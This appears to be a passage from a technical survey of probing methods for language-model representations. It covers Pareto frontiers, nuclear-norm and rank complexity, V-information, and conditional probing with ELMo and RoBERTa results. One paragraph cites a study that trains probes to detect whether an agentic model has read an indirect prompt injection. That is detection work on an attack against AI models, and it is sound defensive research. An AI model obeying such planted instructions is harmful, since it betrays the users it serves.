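The table gives this curve in bits for two representations in the four-word language: B, which holds the word, and R, which holds the context bit C. The last column gives the curve for R with its scale doubled, so C is stored as 0 or 2.

| Maximum nuclear norm | B | R | R, doubled |
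|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.274 | 0.167 | 0.189 |
| 2 | 0.408 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| 5 | 0.495 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.189 |

With a norm of 1, the best probe on B gives w1 log-odds of +1 for being a noun and w2 log-odds of −1, while w3 and w4 stay at 0. More confidence requires larger weights, so B's V-information keeps rising towards 0.5 bits as the norm grows. On R, the best forecast gives the more likely tag a probability of only 3/4. A norm of 1.55 is enough for that, and larger weights don't increase R's V-information any further.

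Training with the penalty finds points on such a curve. A probe that minimises the training loss plus λ times its norm has the lowest training loss of all probes with an equal or smaller norm. If another of these probes had a lower loss, its total would also be lower, so the first probe would not be the minimiser. The curve is only an estimate of V-information, because the sample is finite and the optimiser may stop before reaching the minimum.

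With accuracy on the vertical axis, the graph no longer shows V-information. The true frontier for linear probes is also flat if complexity is measured by the nuclear norm. Dividing all of a probe's weights and biases by 1,000 makes its nuclear norm 1,000 times smaller, but the highest-scoring label for every input stays the same, and so does the accuracy. Linear probes can therefore reach their best possible accuracy at any norm above zero.

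The published curves can rise with complexity because training minimises log loss, and very small weights give a high loss. The curves show the accuracy of the probes that this training finds, not the best accuracy possible at each norm. Shrinking the weights of the most accurate probe on the graph would give a probe that is simpler than nearly all the others and at least as accurate. This doesn't work with rank, because multiplying a matrix by a non-zero number leaves its rank unchanged.

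The link to V-information also requires a bias, but Pimentel and colleagues define their probe as softmax(Wh), where h is the representation, with no bias. Hewitt and colleagues define V-entropy without a null input, so a blind forecast comes from a predictor in V that gives the same output for every input. Without a bias, the only such predictor is usually the zero-weight probe, whose forecast is uniform.

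This can make an irrelevant representation look informative. Suppose three in four words are nouns, the rest are verbs, and the representation is a single number, either 1 or 2 at random. The zero-weight probe has a loss of 1 bit. A probe that multiplies the number by 0.67 to get the log-odds of a noun has a loss of 0.83 bits. The representation appears to carry 0.17 bits, although the probe only uses it as a substitute for a bias term.

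Pimentel and colleagues mention in a footnote that attaching a constant 1 to the vector adds a bias, which gives W an extra column. This works with a limit on rank, because a constant forecast only needs a matrix of rank 1. With the nuclear norm, however, the bias counts towards the limit. Matching a ratio of three nouns to one verb requires a norm of 0.78, so below that limit, part of the rise in the curve comes from the probe learning how common each label is. Optional ignorance generally fails too, because a probe with small weights can use a long vector to make a more confident forecast than the bias alone could make within the limit. Probe-Ably avoids both problems by keeping the bias separate and penalising only W.

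Measuring complexity by memorisation breaks the link in another way. We could define a family for each c, made up of all networks that fit at most a share c of the shuffled labels. These families would be nested, but they would differ between fastText and BERT, because the same network can memorise more with BERT. Comparing the two representations at the same c would therefore not compare what one fixed family can extract from each. The families would also depend on training set size, since fitting a million random labels is harder than fitting a thousand. Dropout makes memorising harder without changing which functions a network can compute, so two probes with the same predictive family can have different complexities.

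### Dependence on scale

If we double every number in a representation, a linear probe can make the same forecasts with weights half as large, which halves its nuclear norm. In the table above, when the maximum norm is 0.5, B has more V-information than R but less than the doubled R, even though doubling adds no information and doesn't change the representation's geometry.

Doubling the scale of P and Q halves the complexity of every probe, as measured by nuclear norm. P's steps then come at 0.1 and 0.5, and the areas up to a complexity of 1 are 0.685 for P and 0.75 for Q. These are the same areas as with the original scale and a cap of 2, so rescaling both representations can reverse their ranking, just as changing the cap can.

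Rotating the representation doesn't change the nuclear norm, but stretching the representation more in some directions than in others can change the frontier. Rank doesn't change under any invertible linear map. An experimenter who uses the nuclear norm could first rescale all representations to the same average length, or give each component the same variance, but the two conventions may lead to different rankings.

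Scale may also have affected the comparison between one-hot vectors and BERT. Pimentel and colleagues trained the vectors they call one-hot together with the probe, but kept every other representation fixed. If the penalty applies only to W, as their formula indicates, training can enlarge these vectors and shrink W without changing the predictions. The one-hot representation may therefore do well at low nuclear norms not only because it identifies the word, but also because its scale can grow.

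## What the Pareto experiments found

Pimentel and colleagues tried Pareto probing on Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish, using annotated sentences from Universal Dependencies, a project that applies one grammatical scheme to many languages. They used three contextual models from 2018 and 2019: multilingual BERT for all five languages, and ALBERT and RoBERTa, which were trained only on English text, for English. The other representations were fastText, random vectors and trainable vectors they call one-hot, all of which give a word the same vector in every sentence.

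The experiments used three tasks. In part-of-speech labelling, the probe predicts a word's tag from that word's vector alone. In dependency-arc labelling, it predicts the relation between two words already known to be linked, such as subject or object, from their vectors. In full parsing, it has to find the links itself. For each language and representation, the first two tasks used 100 linear probes and 50 multilayer perceptrons.

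### Simple probes and word identity

When the nuclear norm had to be very small, one-hot vectors gave the best accuracy in every language, because they identify the word directly.

Word identity is enough for much of the task. Pimentel and colleagues built a dictionary that gives each word its most common tag in the training set, and gives unknown words the most common tag overall. For arcs, the dictionary uses the pair of words, then falls back on each word separately. The table shows the dictionary's accuracy on test data.

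| Task | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech labelling | 86% | 86% | 87% | 72% | 83% |
| Dependency-arc labelling | 67% | 68% | 63% | 62% | 58% |

A probe on one-hot vectors can hardly tag more accurately than the dictionary, since both have the same information, but it gets close to the dictionary's accuracy even at low complexity. Each hypervolume is in effect the average accuracy along a frontier. With complexity measured by the nuclear norm, the one-hot average for English tags is 0.85, one point below the dictionary. In the other languages it is two or three points below.

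FastText does better than the dictionary in Finnish (0.90) and Turkish (0.88), although its vectors don't depend on context either. It builds them partly from letter sequences, so a probe can probably predict the tag of a rare or unseen word from its ending. This is especially useful in languages with many inflected forms.

Pimentel and colleagues report that fastText and one-hot vectors Pareto-dominate BERT on part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, with higher accuracy at any nuclear norm. This can only be true of the two together, because one-hot vectors alone have a smaller hypervolume than BERT in all three languages (0.84 against 0.86 in Finnish, for example), and a frontier above BERT's everywhere would have a larger one. Presumably one-hot vectors are more accurate with the simplest probes and fastText is more accurate with the rest. In English, one-hot vectors are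 the most accurate with the simplest probes and ALBERT is the most accurate with the rest.

### Three measures, different rankings

The comparison between BERT and fastText also depends on how we measure complexity. These are the hypervolumes for part-of-speech labelling, with BERT's first in each pair.

| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
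| English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.69 |

Only English and Turkish have the same winner in all three columns. In Finnish, fastText is 4 points ahead of BERT by nuclear norm, 2 points behind by rank, and tied with it by shuffled labels.

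Rank is the safest measure of probe complexity here, because the nuclear norm depends on the scale of the vectors, and measuring complexity with shuffled labels makes probes on BERT count as more complex. With rank, BERT has the highest hypervolume in four of the five languages, but its lead is never more than 4 points, and the hypervolumes have no error estimates.

One-hot and random vectors make the effect of the measure clearer, because both contain only the word's identity. On Basque tags, one-hot vectors lead by 0.84 to 0.58 under the nuclear norm, but random vectors lead by 0.63 to 0.57 with shuffled labels. Random vectors also lead with shuffled labels in Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. This is probably because training the vectors in the one-hot case helps with both the real task and memorisation. The nuclear norm counts only the probe's weights and leaves out the trained vectors, whereas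 the shuffled-label test counts whatever they help the probe memorise.

Results are more consistent for arc labelling, where BERT matches or beats fastText in every language on all three measures. On the rank measure, the largest gap is in English, where BERT scores 0.85 and fastText 0.70.

Shuffling the words as well as the labels made almost no difference on these two tasks. BERT's hypervolumes changed by at most 0.02.

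With the memorisation measures, the frontiers were nearly flat on both tasks. Perceptrons with little capacity to memorise were as accurate as large ones, and linear probes were almost as accurate. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that such "toy" tasks hide how much syntax a contextual model encodes and make word-level vectors look nearly as good.

### Full parsing

They therefore turned to dependency parsing, using a simplified version of a standard parser. One perceptron processes each word's vector as a possible head (the word that others depend on), and another processes it as a possible dependent. A weight matrix combines the two outputs into a score:

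score(i, j) = head(i) · W · dependent(j)

For each dependent j, a softmax over all the words i in the sentence turns the scores into probabilities. The original parser also contains a recurrent network that carries information between words, but Pimentel and colleagues removed it so that any information about context had to come from the representation. They measured accuracy as the share of words attached to the right head. To measure complexity, they shuffled the heads within each sentence and tested how well the parser memorised the shuffled heads.

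| Language | One-hot | Random | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

In English, ALBERT also reached 0.57 and RoBERTa 0.54, while fastText was only a point above random vectors. The shuffled-label gap between BERT and fastText was 4 points for tags, 11 for arc labels and 17 for parsing in English, and 0, 2 and 13 in Finnish. The frontiers also rose with complexity, as expected if the task were harder. Linear probes could no longer match perceptrons, although one-hot vectors still did best among the simplest linear probes.

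Marathi is the exception, with fastText slightly ahead of BERT at 0.27 to 0.25. The Marathi treebank has only a few hundred sentences, so a parser using BERT's vectors may easily memorise the shuffled heads and therefore be counted as complex. Part-of-speech labelling in Marathi fits this explanation, since BERT leads when complexity is measured by nuclear norm or rank but falls 7 points behind when it is measured with shuffled labels. The parsing hypervolumes use only the shuffled-label measure, so they can't show whether the same thing happened in parsing.

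### Does a harder task solve the problem?

The results for Basque, English and Finnish support the call for harder tasks, but the probe changed along with the task. A part-of-speech probe takes one word as input, while the parser compares every pair of words in a sentence using two networks and a matrix. BERT and fastText have the same kind of probe within parsing, so the comparison between them holds for that kind of probe. But the gap between them grows from one task to the next, and we can't attribute that growth to difficulty alone.

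The parser also puts fastText at a particular disadvantage, because without the recurrent network the parser has no separate information about word order. In *I saw the dog chase the cat*, both occurrences of *the* have the same fastText vector, so the parser must give them the same probabilities over possible heads, although one belongs to *dog* and the other to *cat*. BERT receives each word's position as part of its input, so its vectors for the two occurrences can differ even before it has learned any grammar, and this may account for some of its lead in parsing.

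A fairer baseline would be a network that receives the same words and positions but has an untrained encoder. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, included one by resetting the weights of BERT's encoder to random values and keeping its word embeddings. A perceptron probe's accuracy on part-of-speech tags was 90.3% with the trained network and 86.5% with the reset one. On dependency parsing, where they also scored the label of each link, it was 76.7% and 54.1%. The trained encoder's advantage was under 4 points on tagging and over 22 on parsing, which suggests that word order doesn't explain the whole difference. However, they also used a different output layer for parsing than for tagging.

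A harder task helps mainly because a probe can solve less of it from word identity alone. Conditional probing gets the same benefit on a simple task by measuring what the representation adds to word identity.

### Letting the data choose the complexity

In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021), Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues objected that probing sometimes ranks random representations above trained ones. They attributed this to overfitting and proposed to score each pair of representation and probe by its Bayesian evidence. The evidence is the probability that the pair assigns to the observed labels before any training, averaged over the prior on the probe's weights.

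The evidence penalises complexity without a separate axis for it. Ten words can be labelled as nouns or verbs in 1,024 ways. A very flexible probe might spread its probability evenly over all of them, giving the true labelling a probability of 1/1,024. A simpler probe might be able to produce only eight labellings, each with probability 1/8. The simpler probe's evidence is 128 times higher if the true labelling is among those eight, and zero if it isn't.

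Immer and colleagues considered linear and neural probes with many strengths of weight decay, and scored each representation by the single probe with the highest evidence, instead of drawing a frontier as Pimentel and colleagues did. Across 28 tasks, random vectors never beat trained ones. A linear probe was enough for random vectors, while BERT sometimes did better with a non-linear probe.

FastText still outperformed BERT on some tasks involving word forms, so its earlier successes were not due only to the use of hypervolume. But model evidence is closely related to description length, and both favor representations that make a task learnable from the available labels, so the ranking could change with a different amount of data.

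### A frontier for subnetworks

Cao, Sanh and Rush drew a Pareto frontier to compare two kinds of probe on the same model. Their subnetwork probe adds only an output layer to BERT and searches for encoder weights that can be set to zero while the model still performs the task. Each weight has a mask between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts the masks and the output layer, while the original weights stay fixed. A penalty on non-zero masks increases the number of weights removed.

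Cao and colleagues compared the subnetwork probe with a perceptron that had one hidden layer and took the intact network's output as input. To plot the complexity of both probes on one axis, they counted the bits needed to transmit each probe's parameters. A mask takes one bit. A perceptron weight is a real number, so they plotted the perceptron at both 1 bit and 32 bits per weight. They varied the subnetwork probe's complexity by letting a single mask control anything from one weight to a whole matrix, and the perceptron's by limiting the rank of its hidden layer.

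The subnetwork probe was more accurate than the perceptron probe at every level of complexity, even when each perceptron weight was counted as only one bit. On tagging and parsing, the subnetwork probe remained highly accurate with 72 bits, one for each weight matrix, whereas the perceptron's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits.

The figure of 72 bits excludes the trained output layer, which contains thousands of real numbers. Both probes have such a layer, so the omission doesn't favour either, but both are more complex than they appear on the graph. Unlike an ordinary probe, which reads a fixed representation, a subnetwork probe alters the network's computation, so its accuracy measures what BERT can be made to do by pruning.

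Cao and colleagues also tested how much each probe could learn from networks with random weights, where a good probe should fail. When all of BERT was reset, the subnetwork probe scored 30.8 on recognising names and the perceptron scored 53.3. But on tagging, the subnetwork probe scored higher than the perceptron on both kinds of reset network. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reused subnetwork probing with the same form of loss and penalty.

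### Two probes on larger models

Studies of larger language models more often compare a linear probe with one or two non-linear ones. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) did this in six languages for 25 models, up to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The probes predicted a word's inflection, such as past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary entry that *walk* and *walked* share. The non-linear probe had 64 hidden units.

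Inflection was easy to decode at almost every depth. In English, the linear probe's accuracy stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0, and selectivity was typically 0.4 to 0.6. On lexemes, the perceptron was slightly more accurate than the linear probe at most depths but less selective, from which Li and Subramani inferred that part of its extra accuracy came from memorisation. Lexeme selectivity was near zero for both probes, which is hard to avoid because a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme. A probe can therefore solve the real task, like the control task, largely by memorising the label for each word.

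*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the same kind of pattern differently, saying that a large advantage for non-linear probes would indicate that the model encodes spatial relations non-linearly. Comparing one linear probe with one non-linear probe can't distinguish this from memorisation, but a Pareto frontier might. On S, the encrypted representation in the four-word language, accuracy jumps from 75% to 100% with two hidden units and stays there as more are added. A memorising probe would be more likely to keep improving as it grew, and to do so on shuffled labels as well.

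The same ambiguity affects the results in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Zhou and colleagues inserted a two-layer perceptron between a frozen language model and the classifier. The average score over eight tasks, with rare and common labels weighted equally, rose from 62.9 to 67.4 for BERT, from 58.7 to 64.5 for T5, and from 58.8 to 61.9 for Llama-3-8B. They conclude that the perceptron enriches the model's representations. But the perceptron learned from the probing labels while the model stayed frozen, so we can equally regard it as part of a larger probe that extracts more from the same vectors.

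Probes with more capacity don't always perform better. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trains probes to detect whether a model has read text containing a planted instruction. It scores each probe by the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On held-out data, linear probes averaged 0.964 over four layers, while perceptrons ranged from 0.892 to 0.947. Perceptrons with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, averaged 0.897.

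These results also qualify a claim by Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They trained two-layer perceptrons to predict later tokens from the hidden states of a model with 0.3 billion parameters. Accuracy was clearly above chance only for the immediate next token. They argued that these scores are an upper bound on what linear probes could extract, because a linear probe is a special case of a perceptron. But a trained perceptron can do worse than a trained linear probe, as it did in the prompt-injection study, so the bound is guaranteed only for the best predictor in each family. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also warn that a larger probe might fit a mapping that the language model doesn't implement.

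The choice of probe may matter less if the aim is only to rank models or layers. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that non-linear probes were more accurate than linear ones but led to the same conclusions. With both, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was ahead of LLaMA2-7B, and accuracy rose up to layer 20 and then fell. This suggests that the rankings hold at two levels of probe complexity, but they could change at others.

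## Conditional probing: information beyond a baseline

Researchers often judge a representation by comparing it with a simpler one. They train one probe on the representation φ(X) and another on a baseline B, such as the word's context-free vector, and subtract the results:

baselined score = Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B)

Perf is the probe's performance, for example its accuracy. Hewitt and colleagues call this comparison baselined probing. It shows whether φ(X) or the baseline makes a property easier to predict, but it penalises φ(X) for lacking information that the baseline has, even if φ(X) also has information that the baseline lacks.

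Hewitt's blog post *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* illustrates this with a sentence that contains *record* as both a noun and a verb. A probe on context-free vectors must give both occurrences the same tag, and it tags 75% of the words correctly. Hewitt compares these vectors with an artificial representation that encodes a word's part of speech when it is unusual for that word and is otherwise a vector of zeros. A probe on this representation tags 25% of the words correctly, so its baselined score is −50 points, even though the representation supplies the tag that the baseline gets wrong.

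### Adding the representation to the baseline

Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a probe family and a baseline B.
2. Train a probe on [B; φ(X)], which is the baseline vector followed by the representation.
3. Train a probe from the same family on [B; 0], with zeros in place of the representation.
4. Score both probes on held-out examples and subtract:

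conditional score = Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

The zeros keep the input the same length, so both probes can belong to the same family. Any other constant would work, as would training the second probe on B alone. In the example with *record*, the probe given both vectors tags every word correctly, so the conditional score is 100 − 75 = +25 points. Whether the representation repeats information already in the baseline does not affect this score.

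If performance is minus the log loss, the score estimates the conditional V-information:

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

This is how far the V-entropy of Y falls when the representation joins a baseline that was already available.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that for a numerical property, the conditional V-information divided by the variance of the property is the gain in R² from adding φ(X) to a linear regression on B. Suppose R² is 0.5 with the baseline alone, 0.4 with the representation alone and 0.7 with both. The conditional score is then 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, while the baselined score is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

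### V-information with several inputs

The definition by Xu and colleagues has only one input and uses a null value, ∅, when that input is unknown. With two inputs, there are four combinations, because each input could be known or null. Optional ignorance would need a separate condition for each set of inputs the predictor might ignore, and the number of such sets doubles with every new input.

Hewitt and colleagues therefore removed the null value. Their predictors always receive all the inputs, but an unknown input is held at a constant that carries no information about the label. Let c stand for the values of the known inputs and u for those of the unknown ones. A family V must satisfy the following condition for every way of dividing the inputs into known and unknown:

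for every f in V and every fixed u, some f′ in V satisfies f′(c, u′) = f(c, u) for all c and u′

In words, if the family can make certain forecasts while the unknown inputs are held constant, it can make the same forecasts while they vary. A linear probe does this by giving those inputs zero weight and adjusting its bias. The V-entropy given the known inputs C is

H_V(Y | C) = inf E[−log₂ f(C, u)(Y)]

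where u can be any constant, since the condition makes them all equivalent. With a single input, Hewitt and colleagues prove that their definition is equivalent to the original one.

As with a single input, this means conditional V-information is never negative, because every forecast the family can make from B alone is still available when φ(X) is added.

Some families fail the condition. Hewitt and colleagues mention networks whose first layer mixes the inputs with frozen random weights, so that later layers can't separate them. For a simple version, let the tag be a fair bit, let B equal the tag, and let φ(X) be an unrelated fair bit. The family contains only linear classifiers whose input is the sum B + φ(X). When φ(X) is held at 0, the sum equals the tag and the loss can approach zero. When φ(X) varies, the sum is 1 half the time, and the tag is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the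 best average loss is 0.5 bits and the "information" φ(X) adds to B is −0.5 bits.

The formula printed in the paper would still admit this family. It allows a different f′ for each value of c, so a constant forecast always satisfies it. The paper's explanation of the condition and its proof of non-negativity both require a single f′ that works for every c, as in the version above.

Conditional V-information is guaranteed to be zero only if φ(X) is independent of B and Y taken together. This guarantee is also weaker than the one for conditional mutual information, which is zero whenever φ(X) and Y are independent given B.

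### How the two scores are related

Subtracting the baselined score from the conditional score shows exactly what baselined probing penalises. In bits, the two scores are

conditional: H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

baselined: H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | φ(X))

The first term cancels, leaving

conditional − baselined = H_V(Y | φ(X)) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X)) = I_V(B → Y | φ(X))

The difference between the conditional and baselined scores is the V-information that the baseline adds to the representation. It is never negative, so the conditional score is always at least as high as the baselined one. In the regression example, the scores are 0.2 and −0.1, and the difference is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

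The two scores are equal if the baseline adds nothing to the representation. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues defined the conditional mutual information between a representation and a property given a reduced version of that representation, such as one that keeps only a single word. The reduced version is a function of φ(X), so it cannot add mutual information to φ(X), and they could estimate the quantity by training one probe on each and subtracting the scores. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this procedure is the same as baselined probing. With a restricted probe family, subtracting can fail to estimate the conditional information, because φ(X) may determine the word in a form that the probe cannot use, and the baseline B then adds usable information.

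For the same reason, the difference does not always measure how much of the baseline's information the network has discarded. Garg describes the corresponding difference in R² that way, but with linear probes, the network may only have made that information harder to extract.

### The four-word language again

In the four-word language, the baseline B is the word's identity and R is the context bit C. The table gives the scores of linear probes in bits, including those for BR, which holds the word and the context, and S, the encrypted tag with its key. The new representation M works like Hewitt's artificial one. It stores +1 for an ambiguous word used as a noun, −1 for one used as a verb, and 0 for w1 and w2.

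| Representation | V-information alone | Baselined | Conditional | Added by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0.189 | −0.311 | 0.5 | 0.811 |
| M | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| BR | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| S | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The baselined score for R is 0.189 − 0.5 = −0.311 bits. The loss is 0.5 bits with B alone and approaches zero with B and R together, so the conditional score for R given B is 0.5 bits. The two scores differ by 0.811 bits, which is the loss with R alone that adding B removes.

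Selectivity ranked R above BR, and BR above B. Conditional probing gives B a score of zero, since B adds nothing to itself, and gives R, M and BR the same score, because each resolves the ambiguous words once the word's identity is known. The conditional score therefore doesn't show that only BR determines every tag on its own. To measure how much a layer provides on its own, an experimenter still needs the unconditional V-information.

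R provides more information given B (0.5 bits) than it does alone (0.189 bits). Without the word, C only changes the odds of a noun to 3 to 1 or 1 to 3. Once the word is known, C determines the tag of w3 and w4 and is unnecessary for w1 and w2. The conditional score is therefore not simply R's own information minus its overlap with B.

*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) divides the mutual information that several predictors have with a target into redundant information, which more than one predictor carries; unique information, which only one carries; and synergistic information, which no single predictor carries. Conditioning on B removes the redundant part and leaves the unique and synergistic parts. BR loses half a bit from conditioning because it repeats the word's identity, while R gains because the word and the context are more informative together.

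### What "beyond the baseline" means

A conditional score can be positive even when the representation contains no information that the baseline lacks. Suppose a and b are independent fair bits, the baseline B contains both, and the property Y and the representation φ(X) both equal a XOR b. B determines Y, so the conditional mutual information between φ(X) and Y given B is zero. But a linear probe can extract nothing about Y from a and b, for the same reason that it could extract nothing from S. With φ(X) added, the probe can predict Y with confidence arbitrarily close to 1, so the linear conditional V-information is 1 bit, all of it due to the network having already computed the XOR.

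This case also shows why the independence property is weak. B determines both φ(X) and Y, so they are conditionally independent given B, yet φ(X) still provides one bit of conditional V-information about Y.

Hewitt thinks probing should study such work. In his post, he imagines a machine that receives a logical formula and prints one of two nonsense words for each variable, one meaning true and the other false. The resulting assignment satisfies the formula whenever some assignment can. The formula already determines whether it is satisfiable, so the output adds no mutual information, but translating the words is easy while finding a satisfying assignment is probably very hard.

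XOR is also a plausible choice. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites Marks's observation that linear readouts for the XOR of input features are common in language models. In the paper's own toy network, both a feature v₁ and the XOR of v₁ with another feature are linearly decodable, but the XOR needs larger weights, the largest being 13.3, compared with 4 for v₁. A probe with a strong penalty on its weights would therefore extract less of the XOR, which would lower the conditional score.

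The opposite error is also possible. Let Y still be a XOR b, but let B hold only a and φ(X) only b. This is pure synergy, because neither bit alone is informative about Y but together they determine it. The conditional mutual information is 1 bit, but a linear probe on both bits does no better than chance, so the linear conditional V-information is zero.

| Case | Mutual information given B | Linear probes | Multilayer networks |
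|---|---|---|---|
| B holds a and b; φ(X) is a XOR b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B holds a; φ(X) is b | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A linear probe adds a score computed from B to a score computed from φ(X). This let it benefit from the synergy between R and B in the four-word language, where C = 0 favours a noun for both ambiguous words. Suppose we reverse the rule for w4, so that it is a verb when C = 0 and a noun when C = 1. No single weight on C then suits both words, so the V-information from R given B falls from 0.5 bits to zero for linear probes, although the mutual information given B is still 0.5 bits. A result of zero may therefore mean that the effect of context depends on the word in a way that addition can't express.

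Comparing probe families can help to distinguish new information in a representation from computation already done on the baseline. If a linear probe shows a gain and a multilayer probe shows none, as in the first XOR case, the multilayer probe could have done the computation itself from the baseline. If the multilayer probe also shows a gain, the representation either contains new information or reflects computation that this probe can't do either.

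This matters when B is a word's context-free vector and φ(X) is its vector at a later layer. A linear conditional score can then include both information about neighbouring words, which B lacks, and information about the word itself that the layers in between may have rearranged.

### ELMo

Hewitt and Liang left open in 2019 whether part-of-speech probes do better on ELMo's first layer than on its second only because words are easier to identify from the first. Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to test this directly. They conditioned on the context-free vectors, so the probes on both layers had access to the word.

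They measured five properties of English text:

- coarse part of speech, with 17 tags
- fine-grained part of speech, with tags specific to English
- dependency labels
- named entities, such as people and companies
- sentiment, which is positive or negative for each sentence

The first four tasks used OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, and sentiment used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. All the probes were linear with a bias and a softmax. For sentiment, the probe received the average of the sentence's word vectors. The results are in bits of V-information on the development sets.

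| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Conditioning on the word vectors shrinks the first layer's lead on coarse part of speech from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Roughly half of the lead therefore came from the word being easier to identify from the first layer, though rounding makes the share uncertain. The first layer still makes more part-of-speech information linearly available beyond the word vectors, although the second layer's higher selectivity had suggested the opposite.

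As derived earlier, the conditional score exceeds the baselined score by the information the word vectors add to each layer. For coarse tags, they add 0.02 bits to the first layer and 0.04 to the second. More of the word-level information is therefore inaccessible to a linear probe in the second layer, which is consistent with that layer's lower accuracy on the control task. For dependency labels, conditioning reduces the first layer's lead over the second from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. Conditioning makes little difference for named entities and sentiment.

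### RoBERTa

RoBERTa-base shows the trend in more detail because it has an embedding layer followed by twelve contextual layers. A linear probe on the embeddings leaves 0.336 bits of uncertainty about coarse part of speech and 1.468 bits about dependency labels. The scores below, in bits, are these values minus the published V-entropies for later layers.

| Layer | Part of speech, baselined | Part of speech, conditional | Dependency labels, baselined | Dependency labels, conditional |
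|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.195 | 0.641 | 0.705 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.227 | 0.841 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.228 | 0.835 | 0.870 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.220 | 0.722 | 0.786 |

Between layers 4 and 12, the baselined score for part of speech falls by 0.044 bits, but the conditional score falls by only 0.007. The embeddings' contribution grows from 0.004 bits at layer 1 to 0.045 at layer 12, so nearly all of the decline in the baselined score is in information that the embeddings can supply. The baselined score alone would suggest that the network gradually loses grammatical information. Adding the embeddings also raises the tagging accuracy of a probe on the last layer from 96.9% to 97.5%, close to the best result at any layer.

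Hewitt and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech information absent from the embeddings remains accessible much deeper in the network than earlier results had indicated. Some of it may be useful only in combination with the word. The last layer, like R in the four-word language, could hold contextual clues that help a probe much more when the embeddings also identify the word.

Conditioning does not change the trend for the other properties, which are dependency labels, named entities and sentiment. For dependency labels, the conditional score still falls by 0.089 bits between layers 4 and 12, compared with 0.119 for the baselined score. Sentiment peaks at layer 7 on both measures, with 0.181 bits baselined and 0.192 conditional, and drops to 0.060 and 0.080 at the last layer. The embeddings cannot make up for this drop, so a linear probe at the last layer can no longer extract some of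 the information that the network had built from context.

### How precise the scores are

For sentiment on ELMo's first layer, the conditional score is 0.17 bits and the baselined score is 0.18, although in theory the conditional score can never be lower. The derivation applies to the best predictors on the whole distribution, whereas these scores are estimates from trained probes. The scores are also rounded, so the gap before rounding could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.02 bits.

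The same thing happens twice among the sixty comparisons for RoBERTa. Adding the embeddings raises the estimated entropy of sentiment at layer 4 from 0.545 to 0.549 bits, and of named entities at layer 8 from 0.168 to 0.171 bits. Garg found a similar reversal in a transformer trained to combine the results of simulated studies. A linear probe's R² fell from 0.60 on the hidden state alone to 0.59 with a baseline added, but this drop is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.04 across five training runs.

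Hewitt and colleagues' tables include results for probes trained on the RoBERTa embeddings alone and on two copies side by side, which allows a check on the size of such errors. A second copy gives a linear probe nothing new, so the entropies should be equal. They differ by up to 0.004 bits, which is about the size of the two impossible results.

This check does not detect overfitting to a second vector that differs from the first. RoBERTa's vectors have 768 numbers, so adding a layer's vector to the input of a probe for 17 tags adds 768 × 16 = 12,288 free parameters. By the large-sample approximation used earlier for held-out loss, this would lower the estimated gain by about 0.009 bits with a million training words. The effect should be similar for every layer, so it matters less when comparing layers than when deciding whether a small gain is zero.

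RoBERTa's baselined part-of-speech score falls by 0.044 bits, about ten times the difference between one and two copies of the embeddings. The conditional scores for layers 3 to 11 lie between 0.225 and 0.228 bits, too close to rank those layers.

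## Choosing the baseline and reading the size of the gain

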